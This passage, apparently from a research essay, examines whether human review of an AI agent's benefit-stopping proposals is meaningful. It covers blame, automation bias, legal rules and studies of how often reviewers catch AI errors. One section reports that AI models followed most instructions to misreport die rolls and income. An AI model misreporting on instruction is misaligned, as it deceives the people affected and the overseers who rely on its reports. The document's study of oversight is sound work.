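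The third reviewer is most like the caseworker, so people may judge her somewhat less harshly. We can't tell why, because the versions changed the AI system's work, the reviewer's authority and her chances to step in all at once. Liu and Li also don't have complete records of why 18 people who volunteered are missing from the sample.

Other results are less reassuring for the caseworker. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people blamed drivers most for the crashes that they recognised drivers were less able to avoid. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor more responsible, and everyone else connected with the system less responsible, when the AI was supervised rather than fully autonomous. If the public reacts to the benefits agency in the same way, hiring the caseworker protects the agency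 and the developer from blame, even if she can change very little in 96 seconds per file.

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) asked five employees of an Israeli cheese factory about a similar situation. A sensor tells the factory's control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator then flushes the tank with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. In the story the employees were given, an operator obeys a false alert and ruins 2,000 litres of milk. The factory's control-room operator thought the fictional operator had acted mostly correctly and was not very responsible for the loss. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker held the fictional operator fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal.

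The researchers calculated that the operator's causal responsibility was zero. Walking over to look in the tank delays production and is nearly always pointless, so he should obey every alert, which means he adds nothing to the sensor's output. They compare his colleagues' reaction to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character and overlook their situation. But the calculation includes only two options, flushing the tank or walking over to it. In the story, the shift manager had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the real supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called. A call would have taken almost no effort, so the colleagues may have been right to blame him for something.

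### How responsible reviewers feel

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which 60 students sorted simulated factory items into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed a computer's classification of each item. Half the students did a hard version of the task and half an easier one, and all of them worked with both an accurate computer and a less accurate one. The study compared the students' sense of responsibility with their measured influence, which was roughly how much of their choices the light did not explain.

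Students with the hard task had 77% influence with the less accurate computer and 46% with the accurate one, and their felt responsibility fell from 4.3 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Across this experiment and a second one with 30 students, average felt responsibility and average influence had a correlation of 0.94, though that comes from only six averages. Students' opinions of the computer affected how responsible they felt more than their actual influence did. An agency that keeps telling its caseworkers how good the AI agent is might therefore make them feel less responsible without changing anything they do.

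The students also sometimes felt responsible when they weren't doing useful work. With the hard task and the accurate computer, an ideal decision-maker would have had only 12% influence, and the students would have done better by simply following the light.

These experiments also bear on whether people hold others more responsible than themselves in the same situation, but settling this would require asking the same question about both people. Douer and colleagues cite the laboratory results as evidence that people do hold others more responsible, and the raw scores seem to support this. Depending on the task and the computer, students in the first experiment gave themselves average scores between 2.5 and 4.9 and another person between 4.3 and 5.9. However, they rated how much they themselves had used and needed the computer, whereas for another person they rated whether a human "remains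 responsible for the classification process". A student could easily think that they had contributed little and that a human was still responsible. Douer and Meyer rescaled the scores and concluded that the students judged others much as they judged themselves. The rescaled scores show that both ratings fall when the computer improves, but rescaling can hide a difference in overall level.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when software limits the reviewer's choices. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action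 led to a crash.

People with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also chose faster and more accurately, but the right action was always available in the nine rounds that counted, so it was the only one this group could choose. The other groups had crashed more drones through their own mistakes by the time they answered the questions, which may partly explain why they felt more responsible.

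The groups did not differ in their ratings of the drone's developer, but people with one action and people with six rated the AI system differently. Faas and colleagues conclude that participants treated the system as a moral agent, since they rated it about as responsible as its developer. That may read too much into the answers. Participants only rated their agreement that "the system was responsible for the crash", and a person can agree with that while meaning only that the system caused the crash, as winter storms caused the loss of Hart's ship.

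The caseworker can either approve or reject. If the drone result carries over, having those two options is enough to make her feel responsible. Faas and colleagues worry that this effect will tempt designers to offer pseudo-choices. A reject button that she rarely has time to use could leave her feeling guilty about decisions she hardly controls.

Working with a machine doesn't always make people feel less responsible. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used a dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. Two players made the decision jointly, and people whose partner was a machine felt no less responsible or guilty than people whose partner was human. Perhaps these feelings depend on how much of the decision the partner takes over, whether the partner is a human or a machine.

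### Asking a machine to cheat

People may also behave worse when they delegate. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 people one cent per point to report ten die rolls that only they could see, so reporting a six always paid best. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a machine to report for them, using one of three methods.

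| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, found similar rates among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to spell out the cheating. Someone who won't write "if I roll a one, report a six" may still turn a dial toward profit. This fits the large drop at the bottom of the table, but it doesn't explain why honesty also fell among people who had to write the rules, a result the researchers hadn't expected. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the experiments show that delegation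 changed people's behavior, but not whether it made them feel less responsible.

The benefits agency could do something similar without anyone intending to break the law. A director who would never write "stop paying people who still qualify" might happily tell the AI agent to "find savings".

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die game they asked humans and machines for it about equally often. Human agents carried out only 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in a game about declaring income for tax. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. Even with those models, a plain ban on misreporting at the end of the instructions greatly reduced the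 cheating. But the comparison suggests that an organisation can lose employees who would refuse to cheat when it replaces its staff with software.

### What the caseworker learns to do

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. One explanation is that people feel less responsible for a task they share, an idea that *Check the box!* discusses in the context of hiring. Fear of blame could also lead a caseworker who feels fully responsible to accept the output without adequate checking, though the evidence for this is indirect.

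Suppose she expects 4 units of blame if she approves a wrong stop, because the AI agent and the agency will be blamed too, and 9 if she overrules a correct one by herself. To minimize her expected blame, she should approve unless she thinks the proposal is at least 69% likely to be wrong. She would therefore approve many stops she thought were probably wrong. If angry families were a bigger threat to her than auditors, and the two numbers were reversed, she should reject any proposal that seemed more than 31% likely to be wrong.

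The cheese factory example suggests how obeying alerts can become the safer habit for operators. In another of the factory stories, the operator suspects a false alert, goes to check and finds that the tank is indeed empty. Most respondents thought he acted correctly, but three of the five still held him responsible for the 15-minute delay. False alerts are so rare that an operator who suspects one is wrong more than 99% of the time. Checking therefore brings a little blame almost every time, while obeying brings a lot of blame about once a month at most. Obeying is also the cheapest policy at the factory. But at the benefits agency, one proposal in fifty is wrong, and the file may show which.

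If people mostly blame whoever breaks a norm, as Meier and colleagues found, then the agency has some control over how they assign blame through what it treats as normal. For example, if it required a written explanation for every rejection but none for approvals, rejection would become the decision that needs justifying.

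## What makes a human review meaningful

Rules about who must explain a decision can change which mistakes a caseworker fears most, but they don't give her time to read the file. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "effective" and "meaningful" interchangeably and start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

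- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the outcome.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation to tell when and how to step in.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what her role is for.

On their view, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A well-meaning reviewer whose review is ineffective is therefore not responsible for what she misses, unless the failure traces back to an earlier choice of hers. An agency that blames her anyway implies that her review was an effective safeguard.

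The conditions for a meaningful review can be met to different degrees. Sterz and colleagues call a reviewer effective if she is effective enough for her setting, but they don't specify how effective that is.

### Ninety-six seconds per file

The caseworker has causal power over each file because no payment stops until she approves, but only if her rejections count. If the agency passed every rejected proposal to a colleague and stopped the payment when he approved it, she could do little more than delay the decision. Her power is also narrow, since she can save one family's payments but can't change the instructions that will produce the same mistake tomorrow.

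She clearly falls short on epistemic access. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 380 words in 96 seconds, which is less than a full page and leaves no time to think. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, so she may know enough if the error is in the first paragraph, but not if it is on page forty, and she can't tell beforehand where it will be. If she reads the AI agent's proposal first, she is also more likely to notice evidence that fits it and overlook the rest, an effect called anchoring.

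The quota also makes self-control difficult because it fills her whole day, and an hour of breaks would cut her time to 84 seconds per file. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander, and they count such oversight as ineffective. The caseworker is busier, but her work is repetitive and the right answer is "approve" 98% of the time. She may well meet the self-control requirement at nine in the morning but no longer meet it by four in the afternoon.

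The caseworker probably has good intentions, but the agency wants her both to protect claimants and to clear the queue. Sterz and colleagues warn about such conflicts, using the example of an HR manager who has to keep hiring fair while inviting only the best candidates. If the agency rates the caseworker on files completed, the time she spends checking a file lowers her rating.

### What would have to change

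The obvious remedy is to give the caseworker more time. At 20 minutes per file she could check 24 of the day's 300 files, and an agency that can't afford more caseworkers could use software to choose which 24. Suppose the software cleared the other 276 and sent her five of the six wrong proposals. She could then catch up to five errors a day, but nobody would have reviewed the 276, and the agency could no longer say that a person checks every stop.

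She would also do better to read the evidence and write down her own view before seeing the proposal. Sterz and colleagues suggest this order to reduce anchoring. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies research on job design to connect self-control with stimulating work and autonomy, and suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely. The agency could give her breaks and more varied work, stop rating her on speed, and ask for the same kind of written reasons whether she approves or rejects a proposal.

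Even then, the caseworker could miss errors that only show up across many files. If the agent gets 10% of proposals wrong for claimants whose illness comes and goes, each mistake may look like an isolated slip to the person handling that file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes several layers of oversight. One person corrects single outputs as they appear, others look for patterns and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. At the benefits agency, someone would have to study the caseworker's rejections and be able to get the agent changed.

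### Tracking and tracing

One can also ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software and rules is under human control. This question comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they give two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

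The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that it would have acted differently if the facts had differed in a way that matters. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies well, but it was checking for snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits agent might similarly learn that claimants who rarely see a doctor have usually recovered. It would be right about most of them, but it would also propose cutting off people who are too ill to travel. Since the condition applies to the whole system, the agency could still meet it if its caseworkers reliably caught those cases.

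Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody meets the condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits agency would fail in the same way if the developer's engineers knew that the agent misreads some illnesses but thought this was the agency's problem, while the agency's director accepted responsibility but believed a sales brochure that overstated the agent's abilities.

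On this theory, a human at the last step is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An agency might have meaningful control with no caseworker at all, if the agent stopped payments only in cases it handles reliably and a well-informed director answered for the results. But control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A director who deliberately used the agent to cut off eligible people would have meaningful control and would clearly be to blame. If the theory is meant to protect claimants, it therefore needs something like Sterz and colleagues' fitting intentions.

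Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons often don't settle what a system should do. Suppose the agency has one emergency grant left and two families who need it, one with a newborn and one caring for a dying parent. Perhaps neither has the stronger claim. Their claims don't seem exactly equal either, since an extra $10 of debt for one family wouldn't seem to settle the choice. Tracking requires the system to follow the balance of reasons, but here that balance doesn't favor either family. A designer could give each reason a score, but Kozlovski thinks this would mean inventing a unit of measurement that may not exist. Tracing becomes harder too. If the agent recommends the first family "because of the newborn", the director can repeat that explanation but can't use it to show the second family why the newborn counted for more than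 the dying parent.

This is a gap in the theory, though it doesn't affect the wrongful stop, where the law gave a right answer. One solution would be for the agent to make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle what to do. Kozlovski replies that such a system could be of little use if these cases are common.

A more practical complaint is that the theory doesn't tell engineers what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, respond with four properties that a system should have:

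- It has explicit moral limits as well as technical ones. The agency might bar the agent from proposing stops for illnesses that come and go.
- The people and the AI agents have compatible pictures of the task and of one another's abilities. At the agency, they would have to mean the same thing by "recovered".
- A person's responsibility doesn't exceed her authority, and her authority doesn't exceed her ability.
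- Explicit links connect what the AI agent does to decisions by people who know they are responsible. The record of a wrongful stop should lead to whoever set the quota, as well as to the caseworker.

The rule about ability is the most useful one for the caseworker. She has authority over 300 files a day but can properly check only about 24, so the agency has given her more authority than she can use. But the rule includes no method for measuring ability, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral limits will remain unclear, so engineers would still have to make many of the hardest judgments.

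### Imitations of review

A review that fails these tests can still appear adequate. A rubber stamp is a review by someone who could change the outcome but approves it without making a decision of their own. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, say that a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already determined adds only "a veneer of human oversight".

In a pseudo-choice, the reviewer decides, but her decision makes no difference. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace where others ignore the reviewer's actions by default. They distinguish pseudo-choices from real options that are merely unattractive. The caseworker's reject button is a real option because using it keeps a family's payments going, but the agency could make it a pseudo-choice by having managers reverse nearly every rejection. More time might fix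 rubber-stamping but not a pseudo-choice, since the agency would still ignore the better-informed decisions. The lack of a meaningful choice may also affect how reviewers see their situation. Faas and colleagues report that people without one in the drone experiment felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person with little control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the person was the human closest to the failure.

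The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a well-known but imperfect example. Only the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed, faced criminal charges. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention. They also found that Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, had cut its test-car crews from two people to one, and had done too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention.

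The driver had causal power, and she would have had the knowledge she needed if she had watched the road. Uber's arrangement undermined her self-control, because it left her alone to watch a car that mostly drove itself. Kozlovski uses the crash to explain the tracing condition, which a company can't meet just by naming the safety driver as the responsible person. It also has to train her and design the system so that she can act on that responsibility. She was negligent, but that doesn't excuse Uber's choices. The caseworker would be a clearer case of a moral crumple zone, since she couldn't read forty pages in 96 seconds however attentive she was.

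### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as when another law authorizes such decisions and protects the people affected. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think that the vast majority of AI systems are probably not "solely automated". The restriction gives an agency an incentive to add a person to the process, even if she only rubber-stamps the results.

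European data protection regulators tried to remove this incentive in guidance they revised in 2018. Under the guidance, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The caseworker has the authority, but she can't consider all the data in 96 seconds. If the agency were in the EU, regulators might well treat its stops as fully automated. This could help the family, because the agency would then need a law that permits automated stops and safeguards claimants, for example by letting them ask a person to reconsider.

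In 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, the agent's proposal might count as the decision if the caseworker relies on it heavily. Her approval rate alone wouldn't prove that she does, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 98% of the proposals.

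Article 14 of the AI Act is more detailed. It requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues, who worked from the near-final text, see causal power, epistemic access and self-control reflected in this list, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also point out that the list doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs, which for the caseworker include the medical reports. The list also sets no minimum time for a review, so a caseworker who is aware of automation bias may still not have time to correct for it.

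None of this binds the agency yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 along with other duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1–3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 14. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new starting dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the agency's, and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. An agency that already uses such a system may have longer. According to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make existing systems comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner.

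### Whether oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

Ben Green, who studied 41 policy documents from around the world, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He says they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Wilson and colleagues quote him as writing that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". For example, an agency that could never justify letting a faulty AI agent stop payments by itself might win approval by adding a caseworker to oversee it. The agency could then blame the caseworker when the agent fails. Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of phrases like "human in the loop" "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

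If Green is right, a bad review can be worse than none, depending on what the agency would have done without the caseworker. If the agency would have let the agent stop payments anyway, adding her probably does claimants little harm, and she may catch a few errors. If it would have kept its human officials, her presence allowed it to replace them with the agent.

Sterz and colleagues reply that dismissing oversight before working out what makes it effective would be a mistake. That is fair, but clear conditions may not be enough to answer Green, because an agency can claim to meet them. A better answer is to require the agency to show that its review works. Green himself wants evidence that people can perform the oversight before a policy relies on them. Manheim and Homewood similarly ask for a substantive argument that the system, as built, gives the human effective control. Gaube and colleagues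 judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

The agency could test its caseworker by adding to her queue some proposals it knows are wrong, and making sure none takes effect. If it planted three a day for 20 working days and she caught 12 of the 60, it should expect her to miss about five of the six genuine errors each day. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the agency would also need to count the correct proposals she rejected. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model or someone changed the quota.

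An agency has a reason to avoid such a test, because the agency would then know how much harm to expect and would find it harder to claim ignorance later. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 expressly requires such a test.

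## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers have run tests much like the agency's planted errors, mostly on doctors. A larger group of experiments covers a much wider range of tasks but measures only how well people do with and without AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combine such experiments in a meta-analysis that AI agents run and update as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). But where researchers also tested the AI alone, people working with it did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

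The statistic g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose caseworkers checking files alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 would mean that caseworkers with AI average about 75. A g of −0.35 would mean that they average 3.5 points less than the caseworkers alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher.

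The loss rests on much less evidence than the gain, because only 54 experiments, with 171 comparisons, tested the AI alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The standard is also slightly unfair when the two are close, because chance will have helped whichever came out ahead. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, so the gain of 0.53 may be too high.

The results also vary widely. I², which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 93% for the gain and 94% for the loss. An agency's own results could therefore differ greatly from the average. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain the variation. AI helped people most when it was better than they were, which was mainly in tasks that called for a decision. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts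 of the work, and people gained more when the AI explained its answers. These findings are tentative because the features overlap and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

The same three researchers published a meta-analysis in 2024 that covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a similar gain (0.64) and loss (−0.23). According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), teams beat both the human and the AI when the human alone was better than the AI, and typically did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Someone who knows a task better than the software can often tell when to ignore it. The caseworker might be able to do that with 20 minutes per file but not with 96 seconds.

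### What happens when the AI is wrong

A human-AI team's accuracy doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the human caught. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate that number. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following results for all 736 answers.

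| Physician's final answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

When the AI was wrong, the physicians ended up right about a third of the time. They had given the right answer before seeing the AI's on 48 of the 92 occasions, and they kept it on 31. On the other 44 occasions the physician was also wrong at first, and none changed to the right answer.

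The physicians also ended up wrong 67 times when the AI was right, mostly because they kept their own wrong answers. They did much better with the AI than without it, but they would have done better still by copying all its answers, which would have scored 87.5%. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis.

### Giving up a right answer

Automation bias can lead people to abandon a right answer because a machine disagrees. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues studied this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

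People can also miss what an AI system fails to point out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors. But the caseworker could easily miss last year's relapse if the agent's summary of the file left it out.

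Training doesn't seem to prevent reviewers from missing AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, they scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

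The errors might have misled physicians just as much if they had come from a colleague or a textbook, but the trial had no group to test this. It also had no group without recommendations, so part of the 14-point difference may be help that the other physicians got from their recommendations. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. The trial is therefore weak evidence that people trust machines in particular, but better evidence that reviewers miss errors. Missed errors matter to the family whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Warning the caseworker about machines won't help much if she would defer to a senior colleague in the same way.

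Reviewers may not learn to catch an AI's errors even when they get feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, reports two experiments published in July 2026. An AI system classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, although both groups responded equally. Physicians treated a series of these patients and got feedback that could have shown them the classification was wrong, but they generally went on trusting it. In the second experiment the treatment had no effect on anyone, and the physicians failed to notice that too. The caseworker gets even less feedback, since she may never hear what happened to a family after she approved a stop.

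*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much less harm. In its trial, pathologists became less accurate after using AI in only 0.6% of observations, and they adopted an error from the AI in only 0.2%. These figures are reassuring about the system's overall effect, but they don't show how often pathologists caught its errors, because they are shares of all observations and the AI may rarely have been wrong. If an agent is wrong in 2% of files, a caseworker who approves everything will adopt all of its errors, but they will make up only 2% of her files.

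### When checking makes people more confident

Checking an AI's sources doesn't always help a reviewer catch its errors. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians sometimes had the right answer when the AI had a wrong one. They gave up their own answer in 2 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in 15 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

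These numbers are small, and relying on the sources was reasonable. When most of the physicians who rated the sources found support for the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the other questions. But trusting the AI when its sources seemed to support it failed in the cases where a reviewer was most needed. If the benefits agent cited a page of the medical report for every claim, the caseworker could check more files, but a real page that didn't quite support the proposal might persuade her more than no citation.

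Recchia and colleagues found a related problem in people who did their own research. They told participants that an AI system was usually but not always right, and let them look up its claims online. Afterwards the participants were more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's existing beliefs. In another of their studies, people who read arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, presumably because the arguments also made them doubt some correct answers.

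The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. The other two formats produced no statistically significant gain.

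| Format of the AI's advice | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 5.0 (not significant) | 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 2.5 (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps physicians find errors. Step-by-step reasoning clearly worked better than the list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with it as with a plain diagnosis. The AI also got one more case right with step-by-step reasoning than with a plain diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. The AI alone did better than any of the groups.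 *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

A warning about a particular answer may work better than a general explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. Researchers had inserted errors into three of ChatGPT's six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Three other AI models produced the ratings, so the physicians caught more errors partly because other AI had flagged them. Such ratings would help less with errors that all the models make.

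### Whether humans and AI make different mistakes

A reviewer can improve on an AI system only if she is sometimes right when it is wrong. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a human and an AI together do better than either alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI model, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority answer of several people was correct on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

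Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the AI could therefore have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues chose between their answers based on how confident each was, and their best rule reached 69.3%. That is 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone, or about four more right answers in 952, and the study was much too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to when it was wrong, and on the questions about deception it was no better than chance.

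Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct.

The participants were members of the public recruited online, so experts might have caught more. People and the AI did make some different mistakes. In one set of conversations, for example, people noticed attempts at manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. But as an AI improves, there are fewer errors left to catch. If the benefits agent gets 2% of its proposals wrong, even a caseworker who knew every right answer could correct at most 2% of the proposals. Recchia and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment in which people working with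 AI did better than either people or AI alone. When they reanalysed the data, they found that the participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

The best team result in these studies comes from a trial in which the physician and the AI each analysed the case before the AI compared their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the two teams was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of a few points. In an earlier trial on the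 same cases, physicians scored 76% with an ordinary version of GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the AI alone scored 92%, so how physicians and the AI worked together seems to have mattered.

Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. In one respect, this goes against the advice that a reviewer should form her own view before seeing the AI's. One possible reason is that the AI deferred too, since it could see the clinicians' answers when they went first. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. If the caseworker writes down her view before seeing the proposal, the agency should probably keep that view from the agent. Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so their trial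 doesn't show how many the clinicians would have caught. Among clinicians who got the AI's opinion second, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

### Losing the skill to check

A caseworker who approves an AI's proposals for years may become worse at judging a file by herself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on a screen during the examination. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when working without the software. The doctors found at least one in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

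That is a worrying drop after such a short time. But Sánchez points out that doctors weren't randomly assigned to use the software, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period when they used similar software. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

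| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

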